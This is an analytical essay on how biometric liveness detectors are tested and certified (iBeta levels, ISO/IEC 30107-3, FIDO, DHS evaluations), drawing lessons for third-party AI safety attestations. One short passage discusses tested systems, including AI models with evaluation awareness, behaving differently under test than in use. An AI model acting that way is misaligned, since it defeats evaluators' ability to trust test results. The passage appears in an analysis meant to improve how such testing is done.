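# What fixed-test security certification teaches about third-party AI safety attestations

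## What a certificate based on a fixed test can and cannot say

In product certification, an outside body checks a product against written requirements and certifies that it meets them. Antivirus programs, cars, payment terminals and the software banks use to check customers' faces are all certified this way. Most buyers could not run the tests themselves, so they rely on the certificate. Companies now sell similar certificates for the safety of AI systems, and some legislators want to require them, so the record of the older schemes is worth knowing.

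Many of these schemes rest on a fixed test suite, in which the tester chooses the test cases, or their categories and budgets, before the test and does not change them in response to the product. This works well for measuring the breaking strength of a bolt, because publishing the test method does not change the bolt. But security depends on what an opponent does next, and the opponent may have read the test method.

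### From a standard to a public letter

A liveness detector is software meant to distinguish a live person in front of a camera from a photo, a screen or a mask. Showing the sensor such a fake to pass as someone else is called a presentation attack, and the detector's task is called presentation attack detection (PAD). In a letter of 25 July, iBeta (2025), a testing laboratory in Colorado, reported on Iris ID's detector, which runs on the company's iBar 600E device. iBeta's staff made 900 attacks, 150 for each of six "species" of fake (paper masks made in one way would be one species), with a limit of eight hours per species. The detector classified none of the fakes as a live person, and iBeta found that the product complied with "Level 1", the easiest of its three levels.

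The letter refers to a standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), written by committees of national standards bodies. The standard contains definitions, error rates to measure and rules for reporting, but no pass mark, according to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide for clients. Its conformance clause, which the Czech standards site Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh reproduces, covers how a laboratory plans, carries out and reports an evaluation. So, strictly, only the evaluation can conform to the standard, and a product can at most perform well in a conforming evaluation. ISO does not check any of this afterwards. It issues no certificates and lets nobody use its logo in connection with certification.

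NVLAP, a programme of the US standards institute NIST, accredits iBeta as a testing laboratory. According to *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), NVLAP reviews a laboratory's management system, visits the site, compares its results with those of other laboratories, and covers its costs with fees from the laboratories it accredits. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2021) lists ISO/IEC 30107-3 among the tests that iBeta may run under its accreditation. This accreditation does not assess Iris ID's detector. On an archived page, NVLAP describes accreditation as "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and does not guarantee the test data. The handbook also requires any test report that mentions NVLAP to warn the client not to use the report to claim product certification or government endorsement.

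The vendor, which makes the product, chooses the laboratory and hires it under a contract. iBeta picks the attacks and, by its own account, refuses clients who want to choose them. Banks and other buyers often decide which test a vendor must pass, but they are not party to the contract and normally see only the public letter. The letter in this case covers only version 2.4.2 of the software, and ISO (2023) warns in the standard that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. By 30 December iBeta (2025) had tested version 2.5.3 on the same device for a Level 2 letter.

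ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. An attestation is a declaration when a vendor makes it about its own product, certification when an independent body makes it about a product, and accreditation when an independent body makes it about a laboratory. By those definitions iBeta's letter looks a lot like a certificate, but iBeta tells clients that they may claim only conformance or compliance, since NIST forbids any claim that a product is certified under an ISO standard. "Attestation" is therefore the safe word for the letter. The standard adds that an attestation does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

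### Three design choices and the reasons for them

Besides the fixed suite, iBeta's letter has two features that are also found in other industries, each for a respectable reason. The vendor chose the tester, and the public learns of the pass but not the details behind it.

The suite is fixed to make the tests repeatable. iBeta assures vendors that it holds all of them to the same current standard. Without that assurance, a vendor that failed could complain that the staff had tried harder on its product than on a rival's, and a buyer could not compare two letters. iBeta does fit the list of species to each product, but it does so in a review before the attacks begin. It is less clear how repeatable this makes the results. The tester's skill matters so much in this field that, as ISO concedes, different laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's error rates. The fixed suite keeps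 the laboratory from searching freely for weaknesses, and its results are still less consistent than those of a fixed test for bolts.

Vendors select the tester because they pay for the test. A Level 1 project takes four to six weeks, according to iBeta's guide, and the vendor has a reason to fund it because it gains sales from the result. If a bank commissioned the test, other banks would benefit without paying. ISO's website even advises companies to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one. A tester chosen this way still counts as a third party under ISO/IEC 17000, which requires independence from the provider. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority, so being paid by the vendor doesn't rule it out. The standard also describes impartiality as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, and a laboratory that hopes for repeat business has a conflict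 of interest in the ordinary sense even if no client controls it. Whether that conflict affects results is an empirical question.

The public sees only passes because test results are confidential. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard accreditors apply to laboratories, treats test information as the client's property. *General Accreditation Guidance*, from the Australian accreditor NATA, explains that everything stays confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release. Publishing which fakes came close to succeeding would help attackers and competitors, and might deter vendors from submitting products. When iBeta passed its first product at the new Level 3, Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* named the vendor, Yoti, but the laboratory described the others still trying only as "several companies".

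One serious omission from the certificate is the rate at which the detector rejects genuine users, known as BPCER. A detector that labelled everyone "fake" would stop all 900 attacks, so a zero rate of wrongly accepted attacks (APCER) means little without the BPCER. iBeta measured Iris ID's BPCER and put it in the final report, but Biometric Update's *iBeta biometrics lab busy with 5 PAD tests, 1 for accuracy* points out that such reports are not public. A detector that rejected everyone would presumably fail, since the table of passed products that iBeta (2021) announced includes its limits on false rejections, but a limit is much less informative than the measured rate.

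The other omission is failed attempts. A detector that wrongly accepts one attack in 500 has about one chance in six of getting through 900 attacks without an error. If its vendor could submit it five times and publish only a success, the chance of at least one error-free run would be 59%. No evidence suggests that Iris ID or iBeta did this, but because only passes are reported, the published results would look the same if they had.

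### Three parties that can adapt

An adaptive attacker who targets the product in use studies its defence and changes the attack until it works. ISO expects that attackers "will try to find and exploit any weakness". iBeta's staff stopped after 150 attacks or eight hours per species, but a criminal with a copy of the same app can continue until the returns no longer justify the effort, and can sell a working method to others.

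Vendors adapt earlier, while designing the product. They cannot choose the attacks, but iBeta's guide names the typical Level 1 species: photographs, paper masks, and short videos on a phone or laptop screen. A vendor can make thousands of these and train its detector on them. This is often good engineering, since real attackers use photographs too. But if the detector learns an accidental feature of those fakes, such as the cut edge of a sheet of paper, the training does not help it against fakes without that feature. A vendor that passes with such a detector gets the same letter as one whose detector also catches other fakes.

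The tested system may also behave differently under test than in use. Designers can cause this deliberately with code that detects test conditions. In a system that learns, it can arise without anyone intending it. This is a current concern for AI models that can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, so it helps to treat them separately. Secret test cases make it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test. They do not stop an attacker from using methods outside the laboratory's list. If a system can recognise tests, secret cases will catch it only if they look like ordinary use.

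### What 150 clean attacks show

Set adaptation aside for a moment and give the fixed test its best case. Suppose an attack of one species succeeds with some unknown probability p at each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprising fluke, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

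$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing recognition systems, gives an example in which 300 independent trials without an error support a claimed error rate of 1% or less.

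For one species in the Iris ID test, n is 150 and the bound is 1.98%. A clean run of that length is therefore compatible with a fake that works about one time in fifty, and also with one that never works. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how far below it the true success rate lies.

Pooling all 900 attacks gives a tighter bound of 0.33%, but it applies only to the average over the six species in equal shares. A detector that let through 2% of one species and none of the other five would have almost exactly that average, and an attacker who had found the weak species would use only that one.

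How bad is 2%? For a single attempt, not very. For an attacker who can keep trying, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

and the odds pass even at the 35th try. A bank can lock an account after a few failures, which helps that account's owner, though an attacker with a list of stolen identities can spread the tries across many accounts. To show with the same confidence that 50 tries would succeed less than 5% of the time, a laboratory would need about 2,900 clean attacks per species, nearly twenty times what iBeta made.

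Even the 2% bound assumes that the attacks are independent, which is generous. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* warns that rules of this kind are over-optimistic, because ten samples from each of a hundred people are not equivalent to a thousand samples from a thousand people. iBeta's guide gives ten subjects for a Level 1 liveness test, which would mean fifteen attacks per face for each species. In the extreme case where all fifteen succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is ten and the bound rises to 26%. The right bound for any real detector is presumably somewhere between 2% and 26%, but nobody can estimate it without the data in the final report.

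The laboratory was harsher than real life in one respect. Its subjects handed over whatever high-quality photos and videos the staff wanted, while a thief may have only a picture from social media. The bound may well be too pessimistic for an attacker who uses the same methods with worse material.

The difficulty is with "the same methods". The derivation depends on future attacks being further draws from the process that produced the test attacks, but an attacker chooses an attack because it works. ISO illustrates the difference with ten species and two imaginary systems. System1 stops 90% of attacks overall, catching everything from nine species and nothing from the tenth. System2 stops 85% of every species. Anyone who learns about the tenth species can use it to get past System1 every time, compared with 15% of the time for System2. ISO judges System1 less secure unless something prevents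 attackers from using the tenth species.

The tenth species in that example was in the test, but many species will not be. ISO estimates that tens of thousands of species could easily be defined for fingerprint sensors from current materials by varying age, thickness, moisture and mixture. It says a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the resulting error rates would still not apply to a new material. More attacks with the six species that iBeta used would lower the 2% upper bound as far as the budget allowed. For a species outside those six, n is zero and the upper bound on its success rate is 100%.

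## The face liveness test under ISO/IEC 30107-3

Two laboratories can both follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 and still disagree about which products pass. ISO wrote the standard mainly as a shared language for testing. Whoever runs a test decides how hard the attacks should be and how many may succeed.

### What ISO fixed and what it left open

The shared part consists of vocabulary, error rates and reporting rules. A laboratory can test a detector alone, a detector together with the camera's quality checks, or a complete system that also compares the face with an enrolled one. It reports the APCER and BPCER for a detector alone, and the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) for a complete system. The IAPAR is the share of attacks of one species that the system accepts as the enrolled person. To fool a complete system, a fake must look like the victim as well as look alive. ISO (2023) calls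 for rating each species separately and cautions against reading much into a rate above zero, which proves only that the fake can work. A tester with more practice might get a higher rate.

The standard sets no pass mark and no levels. Stephanie Schuckers, an engineering professor who helped develop standards in this field, explained in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other* that ISO kept the text vague on purpose because no committee could foresee what every application would need. Schuckers and Elaine Newton had outlined three degrees of attack difficulty in a separate NIST document. The FIDO Alliance, an association of technology companies that sets login standards, adopted the idea, and iBeta uses its own version. "Level 2" therefore describes one laboratory's procedure, and a buyer can't assume that another laboratory means the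 same by it.

ISO (2023) also excludes the security of the whole system and any attack that does not happen at the camera, such as feeding forged video into the data stream behind it (an injection attack). The table of contents does list a clause on iterative testing to find effective fakes, so ISO evidently foresaw laboratories that adjust their attacks as they go, whereas iBeta chooses its species of fake before testing begins.

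### A test at iBeta, step by step

iBeta selects the attack species in a readiness review, based on the level the vendor wants and how the product works. It refuses vendors' requests for particular attacks. Under its current rules, it selects the species "as uniformly as possible" across vendors. If a product asks the user to smile or blink, the testers make fakes that can smile or blink. Beyond such adjustments, the list presumably changes little from one vendor to the next, which is fair to vendors but also makes the list easy to guess.

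iBeta then records the software version and the exact device. Volunteers pose for photographs, record videos or sit for a cast of their face. The testers make the fakes and present them within the time limit, so the eight hours per species at Level 1 include the craft work. They alternate one genuine presentation with three attacks until they have made 50 and 150. The genuine ones measure the BPCER, and iBeta suspends the test if the detector turns away too many real people.

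A standard test ends as soon as the result is settled, according to Biometric Update's *Non-standard biometric tech or project?*, which describes a white paper by iBeta. At Level 1, the first fake that gets through should settle it, so nobody learns how many more the detector would have missed. For clients who want to know, iBeta sells "ad hoc" tests that continue until the testers have used every sample.

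In 2022 iBeta described two levels for liveness-only tests. Level 1 used six species, ten subjects and 900 attacks, with materials limited to $30 per species, and no attack was allowed to succeed. Level 2 used five species, ten subjects and 750 attacks, with materials limited to $300 per species, and up to 1% of attacks were allowed to succeed. A vendor had to complete Level 1 first. In July 2026 iBeta's rules still had the same limits on cost and successful attacks, but they also included a third level. The table combines those rules with the hours and numbers of attacks in recent letters.

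| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's experience | None needed | One earlier test of the same kind | Ten earlier tests and 16 hours of research |
| Cost limit for fakes | $30 | $300 | None stated |
| Time per species | 8 hours | 24 hours | 56 hours |
| Species and total attacks | 6 and 900 | 5 and 750 | 3 and 450 |
| Attacks that may succeed | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Genuine users it may reject | 15% | 15% | 10% |

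The limit on false rejections, in the bottom row, has changed most. iBeta at first set no limit, then capped false rejections at 20% and later at 15%. Its public list shows "None" beside most of the passes from 2018 and 2019. A product can now reject 45 of the 300 genuine presentations in a Level 1 test and still pass.

### Level 3

iBeta could have offered a third level years earlier. In 2021 its biometrics project manager, Gail Audette, gave the reasons against it in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*. To attack a product at that level, her staff would have to know it about as well as its developer did. Clients would find the cost prohibitive. And she doubted that iBeta could repeat the process in the same way for the next vendor, which mattered to her because she wanted to treat all vendors equally.

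By June 2025 iBeta had changed its position. In *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post in Biometric Update, its staff explained that they had bought custom-made, hyper-realistic masks from around the world and commissioned artists to build fakes that imitate the movements some products require. They also planned to adjust lighting and surroundings to each product. A test that staff tailor to each system finds more but is harder to repeat for the next vendor, so Audette's worry about uniformity still applies.

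Yoti, a British identity company, was the first to pass iBeta's Level 3 test. iBeta (2026) made 450 attacks with three species on an iPhone between 30 December and 23 January, and none succeeded. *Yoti's passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3 PAD*, a sponsored post on Biometric Update, says the 5% limit on successful attacks applies to each species separately. It adds that iBeta uses each species in up to 20 attempts, so any repeatable success means failure. That would be right with 20 attempts, because 5% of 20 is one. But iBeta's letter gives 150 attacks per species, so a later product could pass with as many as seven successes for each.

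Biometric Update reports that Yoti had begun rebuilding its detector about 18 months earlier. Its chief executive, Robin Tombs, admitted that the company could not be sure its existing approach, which had passed Levels 1 and 2, would ever reach Level 3. The rebuild is probably the best evidence in the scheme that a harder test makes vendors build better products. It also suggests that the Level 2 pass gave the people who knew the product best little confidence that it could handle masks costing thousands of dollars. Incode followed in February 2026 and Shufti in April.

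### What the letter omits and what the advertisements add

Yoti's Level 3 letter lists the software version, the phone, the dates, the number of species and attacks, the hours allowed and the APCER. It does not name the species or give the number of subjects, and like Iris ID's letter, it omits the BPCER and any earlier failures. Older letters gave a little more detail about the attacks. When iBeta (2020) passed an Idemia product at Level 2, its letter stated that the materials cost under $300 and that the testers could make each fake in less than 24 hours. The Level 2 letter for Iris ID's device has only the phrase "mid-level methods" instead of these cost and time figures.

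The vendor decides how much more the public sees. Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers* reports that iBeta posts a letter only with the vendor's written consent, and that some clients keep even the fact of a test private. Other vendors publish more than they must. Shufti announced a BPCER of 0% in its Level 3 test, according to Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors*. *ISO/IEC 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Testing* (Singh, 2023), a report for the Australian laboratory BixeLab, evaluates a product that runs on software from FaceTec, an American vendor. FaceTec has put the report on its website, although it is marked "Commercial in confidence". So a vendor that believes its numbers are good has no obvious reason to publish only the letter.

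Each letter covers only one version, so iBeta offers a shorter retest for updates. In October 2025, iBeta (2025) tested a new version of Yoti's older detector against eleven species from Levels 1 and 2, with 75 attacks each, and found that it still complied. Halving the number of attacks roughly doubles the upper bound on each species' success rate, from 2% to about 4%.

Vendors claim more for these tests than the laboratory does. iBeta states that a pass is not a certification of the product, but Vendhan, a co-founder of Identy.io, tells buyers in *ISO/IEC 30107-3 PAD Level 2* that the company's software has been "independently certified" with a "perfect score". He describes Level 2 as a test designed to stop, among other things, a $2,000 silicone mask. iBeta limits Level 2 materials to $300, and its letter for Identy.io (iBeta, 2025) refers to "mid-level methods". Tombs, who by then had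 a Level 3 result to promote, said that Level 2 does not stop expert attackers with masks costing more than $300. Some of Vendhan's advice is sound, such as asking for the letter and checking its date. He also tells buyers to check which categories of fake the letter covers, but they could not learn this from the letters for Yoti and Iris ID.

Other vendors make smaller errors. Innovatrics reports that its detector caught all 1,500 fakes in iBeta's tests and continues, "Simply put, it accepts 0% of presentation attacks". The result is good, but even if every attack was independent, it supports only an average acceptance rate below 0.2% for the attack species iBeta tried. It doesn't support any rate for other species. Mantratec's *ISO/IEC 30107 PAD for Buyers* wrongly attributes the three levels to ISO. Yoti's *Proposal to provide Digital Identity Services* (2026), a sales document for the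 British government, labels its liveness detection "NIST Level 2", though NIST accredits the laboratory and has no such level for products.

The laboratory, iBeta, deserves some of the blame. FaceTec (2025) still calls its 2018 and 2019 passes "PAD certification", and iBeta itself used that word until after a NIST audit in March 2019. In a release about Level 3, quoted by Biometric Update, iBeta also called its procedure "the global standard" for measuring how well systems detect presentation attacks.

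### Ten faces and a second try

The number of subjects matters because a detector's mistakes may depend on whose face the fake shows. It might, for instance, do badly with one skin tone. The 26% upper bound given earlier comes from the extreme case, in which a fake of a given person either always works or never does. After a clean test on ten people drawn at random, the bound on the share of faces that a fake can imitate is

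$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Suppose paper masks of one person in ten fool the detector every time. The chance that the ten volunteers include none of those people is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. If masks of one person in five worked, the detector would still pass the test for paper masks 11% of the time.

Real detectors are presumably less extreme. Survey statisticians handle partial clustering by shrinking the sample. With 150 attacks in groups of 15, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of attacks on the same face, the effective number of attacks is roughly

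$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{150}{1 + 14\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.1, this comes to about 62 independent attacks and an upper bound of 5%. With ρ at 0.5, it comes to about 19 and a bound of 15%. The bound for 150 independent attacks would be 2%, so even a mild dependence on the face more than doubles it. When ρ is high, lowering the bound much requires testing more people, because more attacks on the same ten add little.

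The other calculation concerns luck. Take a detector that wrongly accepts one attack in a thousand, at the same rate for every species and face, and let the attacks be independent. It gets through a Level 1 test with probability

$$0.999^{900} \approx 0.41$$

If the vendor may repeat the entire test once with the same product, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^2 \approx 0.65$$

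iBeta does allow retries. According to Biometric Update, a vendor may try again twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing in the testing phase. For the second kind it must sign a change order covering the hours of testing before the failure. This sounds like a fresh start, which is what the 65% assumes. If the testers instead resumed where they had stopped, the vendor could in effect survive one successful attack, and the chance of passing would rise to 77%.

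A detector that misses one attack in a thousand is very good, but a zero limit fails it more often than not through bad luck alone. A detector that misses one in two hundred has a 1% chance of passing the first time and 2% with a retry, so under these assumptions the retry mostly helps products that deserve to pass. These assumptions are generous, though. If a detector's only weakness is that masks of one person in five always fool it, a retry with ten new volunteers raises its chance of passing from 11% to 20%. With the same volunteers it would fail again, unless the vendor had changed the product between tests. Biometric Update's account leaves open whether a vendor may do that. If so, these calculations no longer apply, because the second test is of a different detector, whose maker has learned something from the first test.

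None of these probabilities appears in a letter, and a buyer could not work them out from one. Schuckers advises customers to ask the vendor for the full report.

### FIDO's looser limit

The FIDO Alliance also certifies biometric products, and its pass mark seems lax compared with iBeta's. The January 2022 version of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* allows up to 15% of the attacks of each species to succeed at Level 1 and up to 7% at Level 2. With 150 attacks per species, that means at most 22 successes at Level 1 and 10 at Level 2. Both levels use the same fakes and differ only in the limit, whereas iBeta's levels differ mainly in the fakes. FIDO has tightened its limits since a 2018 draft, which required success rates below 20% for most species and below 50% for all of them.

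Yet iBeta, which sells both tests, told clients in 2022 that FIDO's was "obviously" the more rigorous. One reason is the choice of attacks. A FIDO laboratory uses fourteen species of attack on fifteen subjects and must tailor four of the species to the product's technology. The FIDO secretariat approves the selection. Tailored fakes are more likely to succeed than stock ones, so a sensible limit on successful attacks has to be higher. If the limit were zero, perhaps nobody would pass, and the laboratory would be under pressure to choose easier fakes. iBeta's own limits also rise, from 0% to 5%, as the masks improve.

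A detector that stops every photograph but only 90% of attacks with a fake designed for it would pass a test that used only photographs and allowed no successful attacks. Under FIDO's 7% limit, assuming independent attacks, it would have about an 11% chance of passing against one tailored species of fake and almost no chance of passing against four.

FIDO also counts successful attacks by transaction. In each transaction, the tester keeps presenting the fake until the system accepts it or the permitted attempts run out, and the laboratory caps those at five. If a product allows all five attempts and they are independent, a 15% success rate per transaction corresponds to about 3.2% per attempt, and 7% to about 1.4%. Part of the gap between FIDO's and iBeta's figures therefore comes from the difference in units. FIDO also tests complete systems, so a mask that looks alive but doesn't resemble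 the victim closely enough counts as a failed attack, which favours the vendor.

iBeta accepts a detector that rejects 15% of genuine users. The FIDO Alliance requires a laboratory to recruit at least 245 subjects (for fingerprints or eyes, one person can count as more than one subject) and to show with 80% confidence that the system rejects fewer than 5%. The vendor must also use the same sensitivity setting in this test as in the test with fakes, so it cannot make the system strict for masks and lenient for real people.

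FIDO's test is harder than iBeta's in some respects but not all. FIDO requires laboratories to use two groups of fakes, and neither includes silicone or theatrical masks, which it classes as Level C. iBeta lists silicone, latex and resin masks among its typical Level 2 species. A vendor whose customers worry about masks may therefore learn more from iBeta, and would certainly learn more from its Level 3 test, which did not exist when iBeta praised FIDO's rigour. The vendor also knows about FIDO's tailored species beforehand, because the laboratory must send it the recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing".

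Audette objected to FIDO's approach as it stood in 2021, when by her count the rules prescribed ten of the twelve fakes. She told Biometric Update that if a certifier names the attacks, vendors design their systems to beat those attacks, and attackers learn to use others. She thought FIDO would have to keep updating its list or the certificate would lose its value. The same must be true of the photographs and paper masks in iBeta's Level 1 test, though perhaps more slowly.

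## US government tests of liveness products, and attacks outside the standard

US government bodies have also tested liveness detectors, using fakes they chose themselves, and published the error rates of systems that did badly as well as those that did well. NIST (2023) measured how well passive detectors, which judge an ordinary image without asking the user to do anything, identified various kinds of fake. According to ID R&D, a liveness vendor, NIST told participants about some of the attacks and kept others secret so that nobody could tune a product to them.

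The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) followed with a larger "technology demonstration" in 2024 and a "rally" in 2025. It held both at the Maryland Test Facility, where the contractor SAIC runs the laboratory.

### The 2024 demonstration

DHS chose six active systems from eight applicants and 15 passive systems from 17. Active systems need the user or the device to do something during the capture. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the set-up. In the tests, 661 volunteers took selfies on iOS and Android phones. The active systems were tested on people in person, while the passive ones classified images that the laboratory had already collected. DHS set vendors a goal of rejecting 1% of genuine users and a limit of 3%. The limit for successful attacks was also 3%. DHS also recorded each system's worst result across phones and types of fake, so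 a good average couldn't hide a weakness.

The staff made more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped all of them, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but the worst system accepted 88%. Screens and printouts are about the cheapest fakes, and iBeta uses the same kinds at Level 1. Since DHS published the results under aliases, outsiders can't tell whether the worst system had an iBeta letter.

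The active systems did worse with genuine users. None met the 3% limit, so even the two that stopped every attack turned away too many real people. The median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41%. Active systems rejected 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, ID R&D's passive system stopped every attack and met the usability limit on several phones, so a vendor didn't have to choose between security and usability.

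A bank that opens accounts online also has to check an identity document and match the selfie to it. DHS had tested products for those jobs too, and it calculated how 3,024 combinations of the three components would perform. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and that fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. A user has to pass all three checks, so if each component independently accepted 77% of genuine users, the three together would accept about 46%. The article also promotes testing as a service, so SAIC has an interest in showing that buyers need help choosing, but the figures come from a DHS technical paper.

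### The 2025 rally

The rally's liveness results came out in March 2026. DHS now set two levels for each measure, a "threshold" and a stricter "goal". The threshold for rejecting genuine users was 5%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* does not give the threshold for attacks, but a system with a 3.3% error rate met it, so the threshold must be at least 3.3%.

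Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the threshold for genuine users but only one met the threshold for attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the threshold for genuine users and three met the threshold for attacks. Of all 18 systems, only a passive one from Paravision and an active one from Idemia Public Security met both thresholds.

These figures look bad partly because of how DHS reports them. According to Incode, a vendor that took part, the published APCER is the rate for the worst subtype of attack within the worst class, so a system could miss the threshold because of one kind of fake even if it stopped all the others. Incode asks buyers to look beyond this number. That's reasonable for a buyer who wants to know what is wrong with the product, but the published number is the better guide to security because attackers use whatever works.

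DHS sorted its fakes into class A, the simplest, class B, and class C, which takes specialised equipment and considerable resources. Aware's passive system blocked every class C attack but still missed the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, so simpler fakes must have fooled it. Aware's active system blocked every class A and B attack, and the published pass counts imply that it missed the threshold because of class C. The cost of a fake is evidently a poor guide to whether it will fool a given detector, so a pass against iBeta's Level 3 masks is, by itself, weak evidence that a detector will stop cheap fakes.

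Idemia took part in both years. In 2024 its active system stopped every attack, but in 2025 its entry let through 3.3% of attacks of the worst subtype, so a government result can evidently go out of date in a year too. DHS may have used harder fakes the second time, Idemia may have changed its software or made it more lenient towards genuine users, or the difference may be luck.

Published error rates let readers check vendors' advertising. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims "unmatched spoof resistance" in its announcement, but Paravision's error rate on attacks was about half of Idemia's, and Identy.io's was zero. The company had already revised the announcement a week after issuing it, to "refine language" about these results.

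### Comparing the two kinds of result

Readers can compare an iBeta letter with a rally result only if the vendor reveals its alias. The aliases also change. P9 was ID R&D in 2024 and Paravision in 2025. Five vendors have identified seven of the 18 systems in the rally. Presumably vendors that did well were more willing to identify themselves, so the matched cases probably make the letters look better than a full comparison would. None of the five has claimed A6, the active system that did worst on every measure.

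Three of the five vendors also cite error rates from iBeta:

| Vendor and rally alias | iBeta result | Successful attacks in the rally | Genuine users rejected in the rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, P9 | Level 2: no errors of either kind | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Identy.io, A2 | Levels 1 and 2: no errors of either kind | 0% | 3.4% on Android, 6% on iOS |
| Incode, P1 | Level 3: no errors of either kind | Above the threshold | Below 5% |

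Identy.io's product resisted attacks in both iBeta's tests and the DHS evaluation. In *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company equates iBeta's first two levels with DHS classes A and B, so the product's rejection of every class C attack is evidence that its iBeta letters could not have provided. The product did worse with genuine users in the DHS evaluation, where it narrowly missed the threshold for wrongly rejecting them on iOS, after rejecting none at iBeta.

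Paravision's results look inconsistent but may not be. Paravision (2026) confirms that it was P9, and its 1.7% may come from class C fakes, which iBeta doesn't use at Level 2. Even if iBeta had used the same fake on the same software, a detector that accepts 1.7% of attacks would get through 150 independent attempts without an error with probability

$$0.983^{150} \approx 0.08$$

so a clean run would be unlikely but hardly astonishing. Nor is 1.7% a precise estimate of the true rate, since one success in 60 attempts would produce it. One explanation that probably doesn't work is that Paravision used a stricter setting at iBeta, where a vendor may reject far more genuine users, because iBeta recorded no false rejections either.

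Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* argues that a test is more useful when it is hard enough that products sometimes fail. If two detectors both get perfect scores, buyers can't tell them apart and the vendors learn nothing about what to fix. Paravision did well in the rally and has reason to praise it, but the argument is right. The company also advises customers to ask vendors whether they took part and under which alias.

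Incode's case is harder to interpret because the rally came before its iBeta Level 3 test. In the rally, its passive system had the second-lowest attack error rate of the 12 but missed the threshold. Incode says it passed Level 3 without an error two to three months later, and presents this as evidence of how fast it improves. It may well have fixed the weakness, but it does not name the subtype that fooled its detector in the rally. If that subtype was not among iBeta's three species, the Level 3 result does not show whether the weakness was fixed.

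Versions and settings may differ in all three cases, so these cases can't establish how well iBeta's results predict the government's. Doing that would require identifying the other 11 systems. DHS presumably keeps them anonymous because vendors would otherwise be reluctant to enter a test they might fail in public. As a result, a buyer can see how bad the worst products are but can't tell which ones to avoid.

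### Genuine users in poor light

Laboratories usually run tests in good light, with staff on hand. To find out how much these conditions help, SAIC's researchers and a DHS official ran a separate experiment with 634 paid volunteers in September 2024. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine commercial passive detectors judged the volunteers' selfies. The experiment included no fakes, so it measured only how often the detectors rejected real people.

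Each volunteer used three phones. In the "office light" condition, the room was lit at more than 600 lux, and a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture. The "low light" condition was the same except that the room was nearly dark, at 0 to 20 lux. In the "auto-capture" condition, the room was well lit and the volunteer followed on-screen instructions without help, much as a customer would at home. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users, and a detector met the benchmark if it rejected under 3% of them on its worst phone.

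Seven of the nine detectors met the benchmark in office light, four in auto-capture and one in low light. Based on a statistical model of the errors, a typical detector would reject an estimated 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% in auto-capture and 5.4% in low light. Individual results varied widely. One detector made no errors in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

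One of the nine detectors exceeded even iBeta's 15% cap on false rejections in office light on its worst phone, and four exceeded it in low light. A laboratory that tests one device in a well-lit room would miss most of these failures.

False rejections can cause a security problem after a product is sold. Howard and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who uses such a system is genuine, so a bank whose customers keep getting rejected will be tempted to make the detector more lenient. A more lenient setting lets more fakes through in good light as well as bad. The bank could then be running the tested version of the software at a setting that no laboratory has checked.

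### Attacks that bypass the camera

DHS's liveness tests and iBeta's PAD tests leave out injection attacks, which feed false images into the software behind the camera. Kévin Carta edits the European specification on these attacks and directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that tests for them. His conference talk *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains why they appeal to attackers. When someone plays a deepfake (a synthetic video of the victim) on a screen in front of the phone, good detectors now easily recognise the screen, and filming it degrades the picture. Injecting the video avoids both problems. Better presentation attack detection thus gives attackers a reason to change methods, much as Audette predicted for any published list of fakes.

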